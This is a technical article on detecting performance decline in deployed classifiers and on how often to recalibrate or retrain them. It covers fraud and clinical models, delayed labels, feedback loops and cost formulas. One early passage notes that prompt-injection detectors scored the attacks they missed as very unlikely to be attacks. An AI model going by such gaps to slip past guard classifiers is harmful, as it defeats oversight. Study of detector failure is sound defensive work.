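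A team can target its labeling and check the results continuously. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a system that directs reviewers to large groups of records with uncertain labels and calculates confidence ranges that stay valid at every step. Choosing records poorly widens the ranges but doesn't invalidate them.

Targeting by score can still fail for the same reason as the KS monitor. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested scored the attacks they missed as very unlikely to be attacks, so a reviewer who looked just below the threshold would have found few of them. It therefore makes sense to label some low-scoring cases too, even though reviewers will find nothing in most months.

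### Late and missing labels

No test can detect a rise in misses before the labels arrive. If each missed fraud takes two months to be discovered, the classifier in the running example will have missed about 31 more frauds than usual before the team has any evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test still limits false alarms when labels are late, but waiting for the labels delays detection further. Leong notes that guard classifiers rarely get labels in real time, so a periodic evaluation may find a problem only after days or weeks.

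Late labels can also make recent performance look too good. Suppose complaints reveal half of the missed frauds within a month and the rest later. If the team treats every payment without a complaint as honest, a month with 18 misses will at first look like a month with nine. The team can avoid this by comparing months after the same delay, for example by counting the misses known 30 days after each month ends.

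Some cases never get labels because the classifier's decision prevents the outcome. If a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent unless someone investigates. Treating a flagged patient can likewise prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the flag was correct. Without labels for flagged cases, the bank doesn't know the total number of positives, so it can't calculate a miss rate. Eighteen reported frauds could mean that the classifier now misses a larger share of fraud or that fraud has become 6.5 times as common, and the bank would need to respond differently in each case.

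Investigating a random sample of flagged cases solves this problem if a reviewer can determine whether each case is truly positive. If not, the bank could let a few flagged payments through at random and check which turn out to be fraudulent. In the running example, releasing one flagged payment in 100 would give about 11 labels a month, and about one of those payments would be fraudulent. Missing that fraud would cost about $10,700 a month on average and raise the number of severe harms by about a third. Releasing only payments that score just above the threshold would be much cheaper, since only about 0.2% of payments at the threshold are fraudulent at launch, but the bank would learn little about payments that score higher.

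## Does recalibration restore the original safety?

Recalibration fully restores the original safety only if the classifier still ranks cases as well as it did at launch. If positives now look more like negatives, a team can bring the miss rate back down only by accepting many more false positives. Retraining may recover some of the lost ranking accuracy, but it can also introduce new errors, and its labels may reflect what people did in response to the old classifier.

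### Four repairs

The table lists the main repairs, from the simplest to the most ambitious. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a case is positive. The team estimates the numbers *a* and *b* from recent labelled cases.

| Repair | What changes | Drift it can repair | Labelled positives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | One score | All scores rise or fall by the same amount | 100 or more for a low miss rate |
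| Shift the predictions | New log-odds = *a* + old log-odds | The base rate changes | About 10 |
| Shift and rescale them | New log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds | Predictions become too extreme, or not extreme enough | About 20 |
| Refit the model | The weight of every input | The relation between inputs and truth changes | About 10 per input |

The last three figures come from a rule of thumb that a team needs ten positives for each number it estimates. Reynard and colleagues used this rule to plan their update of T-MACS, the tool for patients with chest pain. A version with extra inputs needed at least 170 positives, which meant 2,464 patients because 6.9% had a heart attack. The rule is a minimum for a stable fit and doesn't guarantee a low miss rate.

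Shifting the log-odds is the same as the base-rate correction, because multiplying all the odds by the same factor adds a constant to their logarithms. Rescaling the log-odds also corrects the spread of the predictions. Kopanitsa's sepsis alert had a calibration slope of 0.69 after its first six months. Rescaling with *b* = 0.69 and no shift changes a predicted risk of 90% to 82% and one of 10% to 18%.

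Only refitting can change how the classifier ranks cases. It is also the most demanding repair, but Jenkins and colleagues cite a procedure for choosing between repairs, which sometimes selected refitting every weight over a simple shift, even in small samples. They also describe a compromise for survival models, which is to fit the model on many years of data and then recalibrate the baseline risk on recent years alone.

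The simplest repair can require many labels. If the team in the running example has 100 recent positives and wants a miss rate of about 2.8%, it could set the threshold at the third-lowest score among them. But the true miss rate could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 7.0% (a 95% range), because the threshold depends on a few unusual cases. If the team assumed that the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it would need to estimate only the mean, and the range would narrow to 1.8% to 4.3%. The narrower range is right only if the assumption holds in the tail, where the team has the least data to check it.

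### The price of lost ranking

When the positives' mean score falls from 5 to 4, shifting and rescaling the log-odds can make the classifier's probabilities exactly right again. The correction is new log-odds = 0.16 + 0.8 × old log-odds. But this correction leaves the AUROC at 0.9977, and the team still has to choose between misses and false positives.

| | Threshold | Misses a month | False positives a month | Average monthly loss | Chance of a severe harm within a year |
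|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 3.09 | 2.8 | 1,000 | $41,000 | 29% |
| After drift, same threshold | 3.09 | 18.1 | 1,000 | $209,000 | 89% |
| After drift, lowest average loss | 2.55 | 7.4 | 5,400 | $135,000 | 59% |
| After drift, original miss rate | 2.09 | 2.8 | 18,300 | $214,000 | 29% |

To restore the original miss rate, the team must keep the threshold 1.91 standard deviations below the positives' mean, which puts it at 2.09. About 1.8% of negatives score above that, so false positives rise about 18-fold and only one flag in 190 is correct. The average loss is then slightly higher than if the team had done nothing.

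The threshold with the lowest average loss removes less than half of the increase in loss since launch, and leaves the chance of a severe harm twice as high as it was at launch. Moving the threshold further to restore the original miss rate would be worthwhile only if the team valued avoiding a severe harm at about $2.7 million, instead of the $1 million in the example. A team especially worried about rare disasters may well value it that highly.

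The team may not have this choice if it has too few reviewers. If they can check only 1,000 flags a month and start with the highest scores, they would still miss about 19 positives, wherever the team set the threshold. The team may also struggle to find the best threshold, as the failed resets in the Bitcoin study showed.

### Recalibrating where decisions are made

Recalibration can improve the overall fit but still leave the probabilities wrong near the threshold. After the drift in the running example, the original model predicts about 64 positives a month when there are actually 100. A team that only shifts the log-odds can bring the predicted total to 100, but the threshold it then picks to minimize loss falls at a score of 2.75 instead of 2.55. As a result, it misses 10.5 positives a month instead of 7.4.

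Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, developed two methods to deal with this. They measure a model's usefulness by its standardised net benefit,

net benefit = share of positives flagged − [*R*/(1 − *R*)] × [(1 − π)/π] × false positive rate,

where *R* is the probability at which doctors should treat and π is the base rate. A perfect model has a net benefit of 1. They prove that a recalibrated model has the highest net benefit its ranking allows if and only if it is calibrated at *R*.

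Both methods estimate *a* and *b*, as standard recalibration does. The weighted method gives more weight to cases whose risk is near *R*. The constrained method first finds the highest net benefit that any threshold could achieve on the data. It then considers only corrections whose net benefit is within one standard error of that maximum, and chooses the one with the best overall fit.

In one simulation, the original model underestimated risks near a threshold of 30% and overestimated them elsewhere. With 5,000 cases, standard recalibration raised the net benefit from 0.430 to 0.455, and the constrained method raised it to 0.504. The difference between the two methods is equivalent to catching about five more positives per 100 cases, with no extra false positives. With 500 cases, the constrained method reached only 0.458, and the weighted method was no better than standard recalibration.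 The constrained and weighted methods also helped less when the model overestimated all risks, because standard recalibration already corrected most of the error.

Mishra and colleagues also recalibrated a heart-disease calculator for 538 Black men in a US study. The calculator predicted an average ten-year risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Doctors recommend statins above a risk of 7.5%, which is between the two figures.

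| Version | Positives flagged | False positive rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 65% | 0.175 |
| Standard recalibration | 55% | 35% | 0.165 |
| Weighted | 76% | 43% | 0.295 |
| Constrained | 58% | 36% | 0.211 |

Standard recalibration corrected an overestimate, but it more than tripled the miss rate, from 13% to 45%, and did not improve the net benefit. But the comparison includes only about 38 events, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The weighted method's interval runs from 0.01 to 0.58.

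Mishra and colleagues advise against recalibrating automatically, because poor calibration may signal a problem that is fixable at its source. If a faulty data feed lowered every score in the running example by 1, lowering the threshold to 2.09 would restore the original performance. But if the threshold stayed at 2.09 after the feed was repaired, it would produce 18,300 false positives a month.

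### Updates that make things worse

Teams often try several possible updates and adopt the one that does best on a validation set. That update's validation score is usually too high because it partly reflects luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this leads to a false improvement, meaning an update that looks better in validation but is no better on separate data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that had looked better were false improvements. The share was 38% to 64% when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% when it was above two points.

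Sunaryono's remedy is to divide the labelled data into three parts, choose an update using two of them and test it on the third, then repeat this with each part as the test set. The team adopts an update only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced false improvements to between 0% and 1.7% of accepted updates. The strict rule will also reject some small but real improvements. The separate data used in the tests came from the same datasets, so the tests don't show whether the accepted updates would have remained improvements after later drift.

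An update can improve a model's average performance but make it much worse for some people. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used 78,475 visits to simulate updates to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The model made its predictions three hours after arrival and flagged the fifth of patients it ranked most likely to need a bed. One update added laboratory results, which some patients didn't yet have. The updated model caught more of the admitted patients overall, but only 4.2% of those without laboratory results. A model retrained on the old inputs caught 18.8% of that group. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

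Patients with laboratory results had displaced patients without them on the list. Better calibration among the patients without results didn't prevent this, but separate thresholds for the two groups restored most or all of the lost detections with almost no downside. Hospital admission is much milder than a severe harm, so the study shows how misses can move between groups but not how much damage they cause.

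The same thing could raise the tail risk in the running example. Suppose that after an update, the classifier catches all 90 familiar positives but misses 27% of the 10 unusual ones, up from 19%. The overall miss rate falls from 2.8% to 2.7%, but if only the unusual misses can cause severe harm, severe harms rise by 42%.

Small declines can also add up over a series of updates, which medical regulators call bio-creep. If each update raises the miss rate by half a percentage point, ten updates raise it from 2.8% to 7.8%. Each step could easily go undetected in a test on 1,000 positives, because the standard error of the measured miss rate is about half a point. In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep was common under approval rules that set no limit on the rate of mistaken approvals. Two stricter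 rules controlled it and still let most useful updates through. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees no longer apply once the data drift. Comparing every version with a fixed maximum miss rate, as well as with its predecessor, would at least make a gradual rise easier to see.

### When success looks like failure

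Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much successful treatment can distort the measured performance of a model whose real performance never changed. When the model's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of positives it caught was about 40% too low and its measured precision was about 65% too low.

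For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will become ill without treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents 40 of the 80 illnesses. The records then contain 60 ill patients, 20 of whom had no flag, so the miss rate appears to be 33% instead of 20%. Precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%.

Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many illnesses the alerts prevented and adding them back. If the alerts led doctors to treat 100 more patients, and treatment prevents illness in 40% of such patients, the correction adds 40 illnesses. The method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, but hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can distort that estimate, and nobody can fully test for them. It also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

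Refitting on uncorrected records is more dangerous than misreading them, because the new model can stop flagging fraud that the old one caught. In the running example, suppose a bank blocks every flagged payment and records it as harmless. The records then contain only about three frauds a month, all with scores below 3.09. A model trained on them would treat payments with the highest scores as safe.

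Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed repeated refitting of this kind. A higher prediction leads to more treatment, which lowers the risk in the next round of data and therefore the next prediction. The predictions settle at a level that includes the effect of this treatment if people respond to them mildly, but alternate between two values indefinitely if people respond strongly enough.

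Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of illness, and doctors give anyone with a predicted risk above 30% a drug that halves the risk. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat the group and only 20% become ill. The second model, refit on those outcomes, predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating the group and 40% become ill. As the refits continue, every second version leaves the whole group untreated, although each version fits its own training data perfectly. Liley and colleagues assume that each refit ignores older data, so a team that kept the earlier records might notice the swings.

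The problem can arise in systems already in use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that family doctors in Scotland could see one version of a score for emergency admissions, and might act on it, while researchers developed the next version.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) simulated this effect using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. With the miss rate of a model that predicts death held at 10%, one retraining on data the model had influenced lowered its specificity (the share of negatives it doesn't flag) by 9% to 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a model for kidney injury was already in use, so another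 team's classifier can cause the problem too. The researchers had to assume how doctors would behave, so the true effect could lie outside these ranges. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports the researchers' advice that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced.

Feedback can also make a bad prediction look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get one, and they die. The next model predicts a 0% chance. Ordinary monitoring would count all these deaths as correct predictions.

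One way to get untouched labels is to hold back a random group of cases from the classifier. Liley and colleagues recommend considering this, but note that people in the group lose the benefit of the predictions. When positives are rare, this loss is serious. In the running example, holding back 10% of cases would provide 10 untouched positives a month, but none of them would be flagged, so total misses would rise from 2.8 a month to about 12.5.

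### Controlling risk when decisions change the data

Another approach is to change the threshold in steps small enough that people's responses can't push the risk above a limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold so cautious that it causes no loss, such as sending every loan application to a human reviewer. They collect labelled cases under that threshold, relax it a little, and repeat. Each new threshold must satisfy

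estimated loss + sampling margin + τ × size of the change ≤ limit.

The estimated loss is the loss the new threshold would have caused on the latest cases. The last term allows for people changing their behaviour in response to the new threshold. If the limit is 30%, the sampling margin is 4 points and τ is 1, relaxing the threshold by 0.1 makes the last term 10 points, so the estimated loss can be at most 16%. The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to be useful.

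With a chosen confidence, such as 90%, every threshold in the sequence keeps the true loss within the limit. This holds only if τ is at least the true rate at which losses respond to the threshold. Teams usually don't know that rate and have to judge it from their knowledge of the field. They also need a fresh, independent set of labelled cases at every step. A lender, for example, must also find out whether applicants sent to a reviewer would have repaid.

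Li, Chen and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated applicants, who lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if this would get them automatic approval. The loss was the share of all applicants who received automatic approval and then failed to repay, and its limit was 30%. With 2,000 labelled cases per step, the method kept the loss within this limit when τ was large enough, and also for some smaller values. Half the applicants were bad risks, so the classifier could miss up to 60% of them and stay within the limit.

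A second version limits CVaR, but it needs a larger τ, at least ten times the response rate for the worst 10% of losses and at least a hundred times for the worst 1%. This makes the steps much smaller. The test on the worst 10% used 10,000 labelled cases per step, and 6.4% of applicants were positive. In the running example, 10,000 random cases would contain about one positive.

The guarantee covers only changes that the threshold causes. If fraudsters found a new method between two steps for a reason unrelated to the threshold, the labelled cases from the previous step would no longer represent the current risk, and the risk under the next threshold could exceed the limit.

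## How often should a classifier be recalibrated or retrained?

A team needs to update its classifier often enough to keep losses between updates within an acceptable limit. The right interval depends on how fast performance falls, how long an update takes and how much it costs. After a sudden change, an alarm can shorten the wait for the next update. Published comparisons differ on whether alarms can replace a regular schedule, but a team worried about rare, severe losses has good reason to use both.

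### The risk between updates

Suppose a team starts an update every *T* months, and each new version enters service *d* months after the newest data that went into it. This gap is the update latency. A version is already *d* months old when it enters service and *T* + *d* months old when the next one replaces it, so its average age in service is *T*/2 + *d*. If the monthly loss rises by *g* for each month of age, then

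average excess loss = *g*(*T*/2 + *d*), and peak excess loss = *g*(*T* + *d*).

In the running example, suppose the positives' mean score falls by 0.1 a month. In the first few months, each month of age raises the number of misses per month by about 0.8. With a latency of a quarter of a month, quarterly updates leave an average of 1.4 extra misses a month and a peak of 2.6, while monthly updates leave an average of 0.6 and a peak of 1.0. The formula underestimates misses for long intervals because each further drop in the scores adds more misses than the last. For yearly updates, it gives a peak of 9.8 extra misses a month, but the true figure is about 22.

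If a sudden change is equally likely at any point between updates that start *T* months apart, the next update starts *T*/2 months after the change on average and takes effect *d* months later. The exposure, meaning the time from the change until an update takes effect, is therefore *T*/2 + *d* months on average and *T* + *d* at most. If an alarm triggers the update after a detection delay of *D* months, the exposure is *D* + *d*. Triggered updates therefore have a shorter average exposure when *D* is less than *T*/2, regardless of *d*.

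The table applies this to the sudden drop in the positives' mean score from 5 to 4, which adds 15.3 misses a month. The latency is again a quarter of a month, and the alarm takes nine days, about as long as the betting test takes if every positive is labeled promptly.

| Update policy | Mean exposure in months | Extra misses on average | Extra misses at worst | Chance of an extra severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
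| Yearly | 6.25 | 96 | 187 | 56% |
| Quarterly | 1.75 | 27 | 50 | 23% |
| Monthly | 0.75 | 11.5 | 19 | 11% |
| Alarm after nine days | 0.55 | 8.4 | No limit if the alarm fails | 8% |

Going from quarterly to monthly updates saves about $168,000 each time such a change happens, but requires eight more updates a year. With one such change a year, monthly updating is worthwhile if each update costs less than about $21,000.

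More generally, let an update cost *K*, let sudden changes happen ν times a month, and let each add *x* to the monthly loss until an update removes it. The average monthly cost is *K*/*T* + ν*x*(*T*/2 + *d*), which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*K* / (ν*x*)).

For steady decline, *g* replaces ν*x*. If an update costs $20,000 and a change that occurs once a year adds $168,000 to the monthly loss, the best interval is about 1.7 months. The best interval grows with the square root of the update cost, so quadrupling that cost only doubles the interval. Latency adds to the loss but doesn't affect the best interval.

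This interval minimises the average cost, but a team may care more about the worst case. To keep any one change from causing more than 20 extra misses, *T* + *d* must be at most 1.3 months, so the team would need to update about once a month.

These calculations assume that every update removes the whole excess loss. As the last section showed, some drift permanently weakens the classifier's ranking, and some updates do harm. If each scheduled update had only a 50% chance of fixing the problem, the mean exposure would rise by one full interval. A quarterly schedule would then average 73 extra misses instead of 27, and there would no longer be a fixed maximum.

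An update also needs enough labelled cases from after the change. An update that starts two days after the change has only about seven new positives to learn from. If labels arrive two months late, scheduled and triggered updates both take two months longer, and the quarterly average rises to 57 extra misses.

### What makes up the latency

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, calculate how long a cautious triggered update takes. The team detects the change while it collects labelled cases from after it. It trains a new model, tries it on part of the traffic, then on all of it, and waits for labels each time. Measured in cases, the whole cycle lasts about

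max(*D*, τ + *n*) + (τ + *n*₁/*p*) + (τ + *n*₂),

where τ is the label delay, *n* is the number of new cases needed for training, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases in the two trials, and *p* is the share of traffic in the partial trial. In their experiments, labels arrived 800 cases late, training needed 1,890 cases, and the trials used 300 and 600, with 20% of traffic in the partial one. If detection is no slower than collecting the training cases, the cycle takes 2,690 + 2,300 + 1,400 = 6,390 cases. The three waits for labels account for more than a third of it.

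When Sadeghian and colleagues added these trials to a policy that retrained after every alarm, its net score fell on 11 of 13 data streams because the trials rejected many useful updates. The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for updates, with a retrain counted as one error. The trials reduced the largest fall in accuracy on only six streams. In the running example, 900 trial cases would contain an average of 0.09 positives, so trials of this size could not measure the miss rate, and planted positives would be a better check.

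### Recalibrating between retrains

Moving a threshold is much quicker than retraining, so a team can do it while it prepares a new model. If retraining took three months after the sudden drop in the running example, lowering the threshold to 2.55 would prevent about 32 misses in the meantime. The team would then have to choose a new threshold for the new model.

Recalibrating very often isn't always better, because it can make performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a model of loan defaults on each year from 2010 to 2018. Recalibrating it every year on the previous year's loans reduced the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026, but the average yearly change in AUROC and calibration error combined rose from 0.032 to 0.042.

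They suggest that each recalibration overreacted to short-term noise. But an average year had more than 100,000 loans, so chance may not be the main reason. Each correction was also a year out of date, so it could push the probabilities the wrong way when the default rate changed.

### Fixed schedules and triggers in simulations

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared four retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The first retrained on a fixed schedule, the second when the recent error rate crossed a limit, and the third when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a difference between older and newer error rates. The fourth never retrained. The first three policies could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run. The runs used synthetic data, network traffic records and loan records, and drift began halfway through each run.

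The table shows average accuracy after the drift began in the synthetic data, for a model that stayed frozen between retrains.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN trigger | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule was clearly better than the error-rate trigger under sudden and gradual drift. The error-rate trigger scored 4.1 points higher when the data switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, but that difference could be due to chance. On the network data, the schedule reached 88.4% accuracy after a sudden change, compared with 61.8% for the ADWIN trigger.

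When the model also learned from each case as its label arrived, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons, and never retraining did about as well as the other policies. Learning from each case would be an attractive option for a team with prompt, reliable labels.

The triggers did worse mainly because their retrains were badly timed. When updates were quick, the error-rate trigger used an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none after it. Its limit was probably too low. It retrained when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%, although the normal rate was about 24%. A 200-case error rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so about one window in seven would exceed the limit by chance, without any drift.

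When retraining took longer, this trigger's accuracy after a sudden drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. The trigger couldn't start a retrain while another was under way, so it still had retrains left when the drift came. The ADWIN trigger, by contrast, retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30% of its budget.

A fixed schedule can also miss retrains if each one takes longer than the scheduled interval. In the simulation, a retrain was due every 500 cases but took 520 cases to complete. The simulation skipped every other retrain because the previous one was still under way, so only about 10 of the planned 20 took place. A team with the same schedule and latency would unintentionally double *T*, the interval between retrains.

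Dasari also examined 590,000 payment records, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The distributions of 190 of the 428 inputs had changed, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. In 51 of 54 trial settings, the ADWIN trigger used its whole budget on false alarms before drift was supposed to begin. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes one way that data can drift without making retraining worthwhile. If the drift affects cases that the model rarely scores, retraining brings little benefit, so a team should consider which cases it receives before it responds to drift.

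These results only partly apply to rare, severe harms. The model was linear, every label arrived immediately, and accuracy counted both kinds of error equally. The sudden drop in the running example hardly changes accuracy, so an error-rate trigger would almost certainly not fire.

### Why other comparisons favour triggers

Sadeghian and colleagues used delayed labels and a different kind of model, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. They compared six policies that ignore the cost of retraining. When one retrain counted as no more than five errors, retraining every 2,700 cases had the best average rank and retraining after every ADWIN alarm had the second best. When one retrain counted as 200 errors, the fixed schedule came fifth, behind never retraining, though differences that large could be due to chance. They kept the interval at 2,700 cases throughout, but under the square-root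 formula it should become about 14 times as long when the cost of retraining rises 200-fold.

Their results on recurring drift also differ from Dasari's. The fixed schedule's net score was about 12% higher than the ADWIN trigger's on data from insect sensors, but about 1% lower on weather data with artificial reversals. A schedule with frequent retrains can follow conditions that come and go, but Dasari's tight budget allowed too few retrains to do this.

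In simulations in Katz (2026), *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, a tuned retraining trigger did better than a fixed schedule. A second copy of a forecasting model learned from every batch of data while the deployed copy stayed fixed. The trigger fired when the two copies had moved further apart than expected for the deployed copy's age. Katz tuned both the trigger and the schedule on practice data before comparing them. In all 72 settings with drift, the trigger had a lower combined cost of retraining and outdated predictions, by about a third on average. Without drift, the trigger retrained the model 1.4 times in 200 periods, compared with 47 for the schedule.

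Katz's trigger had no fixed budget, labels arrived in every period, and updates took effect in the next period. The simulated data also matched the form of the model. These conditions favour triggers, but the comparison shows that Dasari's results are due partly to badly tuned triggers and partly to the difficulty of detecting drift.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* also found that triggered retraining came close to the accuracy of retraining on every batch, with fewer retrains. The researchers chose each model's settings using its test data and did not include latency or a limit on retrains. Their models classified malware by family rather than separating malware from harmless programs.

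### When is a retrain worth its cost?

A team can also decide each period whether to retrain. The simplest rule, given by Katz, is to retrain when the expected loss from waiting another period exceeds the cost of retraining. If retraining costs $20,000 and an outdated model would add $168,000 to next month's losses, the team should retrain if it thinks there is more than a 12% chance that the model is outdated. A team that waits until it is nearly certain will often wait too long. However, the rule covers only one period, so it leaves out the value of the evidence that another month would bring.

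In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast the error rates of current and future models from a few earlier error rates. They then compare the likely total cost of retraining now with that of keeping the current model. To allow for uncertainty, they use a high estimate of each cost, the 95th percentile.

They also prove an upper limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile. Let *k* be the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Let *L* be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. Over *M* periods, the best number of retrains is at most

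*M* − √(*k*/*L*).

With eight periods, *L* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.1, the limit is 4.8, so at most four retrains are worthwhile. With *k* = 0.9, the limit is below zero, so no retraining is worthwhile.

The method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs. On electricity price data, it retrained 0.1 times on average when the retraining cost was high and 2.5 times when it was low. The best schedule in hindsight had 0 and 5.6 retrains, respectively, so the method retrained too rarely when the cost was low. Triggers based on drift detection retrained equally often at both costs, because cost isn't one of their inputs.

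When positives are rare, the choice of loss matters more than the forecasting method. In the running example, the average error at launch costs about $41 because nearly all errors are false positives. A team that used this average for every error would estimate the damage from the sudden drop at about $600 a month instead of the true $168,000, and would probably decide not to retrain. The forecasts would have to use the cost of each kind of error, but few teams have enough past misses to predict that cost well.

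### Evidence from a hospital and a lender

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth to simulate five years of using a model that estimated each child's chance of admission. Adding up these chances for a day gave the expected number of beds needed that day. The bed error is the difference between this number and the actual number of admissions.

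| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily bed error | Standard deviation of bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Every 2 months | 0.841 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 | 5.3 |

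The retraining schedule hardly affected the AUROC, but it did affect the bed error. By 2024, the error had reached 10.6 beds a day without retraining, compared with 1.8 with weekly retraining. For retraining intervals of up to a year, the results roughly fit the formula for steady decline, with the error growing by about a quarter of a bed for each month of the model's average age. For retraining every two years, the formula predicts an error of 5.6 beds, but the actual error was 3.9. That schedule had only two updates in the five years, so lucky timing may explain the difference.

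Retraining every three months gave a median error of 2.5 beds, close to the 2.1 for weekly retraining, but the standard deviation was more than twice as large. A few very bad weeks, which the median hides, must account for much of that difference. One possible cause is that the model was retrained on unusual data and then used for three months.

Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly and suggest studying extra updates when the bed error crosses a limit. A full retrain took about five minutes, and the hospital soon knew which children it had admitted. Few teams can both retrain and get labels this quickly. The study measured errors in daily totals, where errors for individual patients can cancel out, so it doesn't show how often the model missed a child who needed care.

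The loan study by Rahman and Tabassum offers weaker evidence for triggers. A policy of updating the model only when both drift and performance crossed set limits led to one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. The model's average AUROC was 0.641 under this policy, compared with 0.661 with yearly retraining and 0.608 with no updates. Its performance was slightly steadier overall than with yearly retraining, but its drops were larger on average.

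The uncertainty ranges for these measures overlap, and the researchers chose the trigger's limits using the same nine years of data they tested it on. A real lender wouldn't have known those limits in advance and might have waited years to learn which loans would default. This study deserves less weight than the hospital study because it has one dataset and only nine yearly results.

### Combining a schedule with an alarm

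A fixed schedule works best when decline is steady, updates take few resources or alarms are unreliable. An alarm is more useful when changes are sudden and rare, updates take many resources and the team gets evidence of misses quickly. If the team uses both, the alarm shortens most periods of degraded performance, and the schedule limits how long the others last.

Suppose the nine-day alarm detects 80% of sudden changes in the running example and never detects the rest. The table gives the extra misses in the year after a change, assuming a latency of a quarter of a month.

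| Policy | Average extra misses | Extra misses at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly schedule only | 27 | 50 |
| Alarm only | 43 | 184 |
| Both | 12 | 50 |

Adding the alarm to a quarterly schedule reduces the average number of extra misses to about what monthly updates would achieve, but the worst case stays at 50. To lower the worst case, the team has to shorten the interval. Compared with the schedule alone, the alarm prevents about $164,000 of losses per change, so with one change a year, an occasional $20,000 false alarm is easy to justify. If the number of retrains is limited, the team should reserve some for the schedule so that false alarms don't use them all.

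In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate combination. Their system monitors unlabelled data for drift and labels a small random sample of recent cases. It uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If this limit is acceptable, the system makes only corrections that need few resources. If not, it passes cases to people and prepares to retrain or to restore an earlier version. A minimum gap between retrains prevents a run of alarms from causing repeated updates.

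They report that the system almost never operated above its error limit without passing cases to people, and that it did better than retraining on a schedule. The tests included tumour images, drawings and photographs, and synthetic data. Unlike a faster alarm or a shorter interval, passing cases to people reduces the harm during the latency. When positives are very rare, however, a small random sample can't give a useful limit on the miss rate, so the team would need planted positives or targeted labelling.

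How much to retrain straight after an alarm depends on how long the new conditions will last. Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* that, with a limited budget, it is best to train at full speed immediately if conditions become more likely to end soon the longer they have lasted. If they instead become less likely to end soon, a team can do better by saving some of its effort for the conditions that last. For example, most new fraud methods might disappear within days, while the few that survive a month go on for years. This analysis minimises average loss, so a team that fears one disastrous week may still prefer to act at once.

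Beytur and colleagues also point out that users don't benefit from a retrained model until it reaches them. More frequent training achieves little if the organisation releases new versions only twice a year.

No schedule helps with positives that nobody has identified. If a new kind of fraud always scores below the threshold and no customer reports it, each retraining will teach the classifier to keep passing it unless the bank also labels some low-scoring payments.
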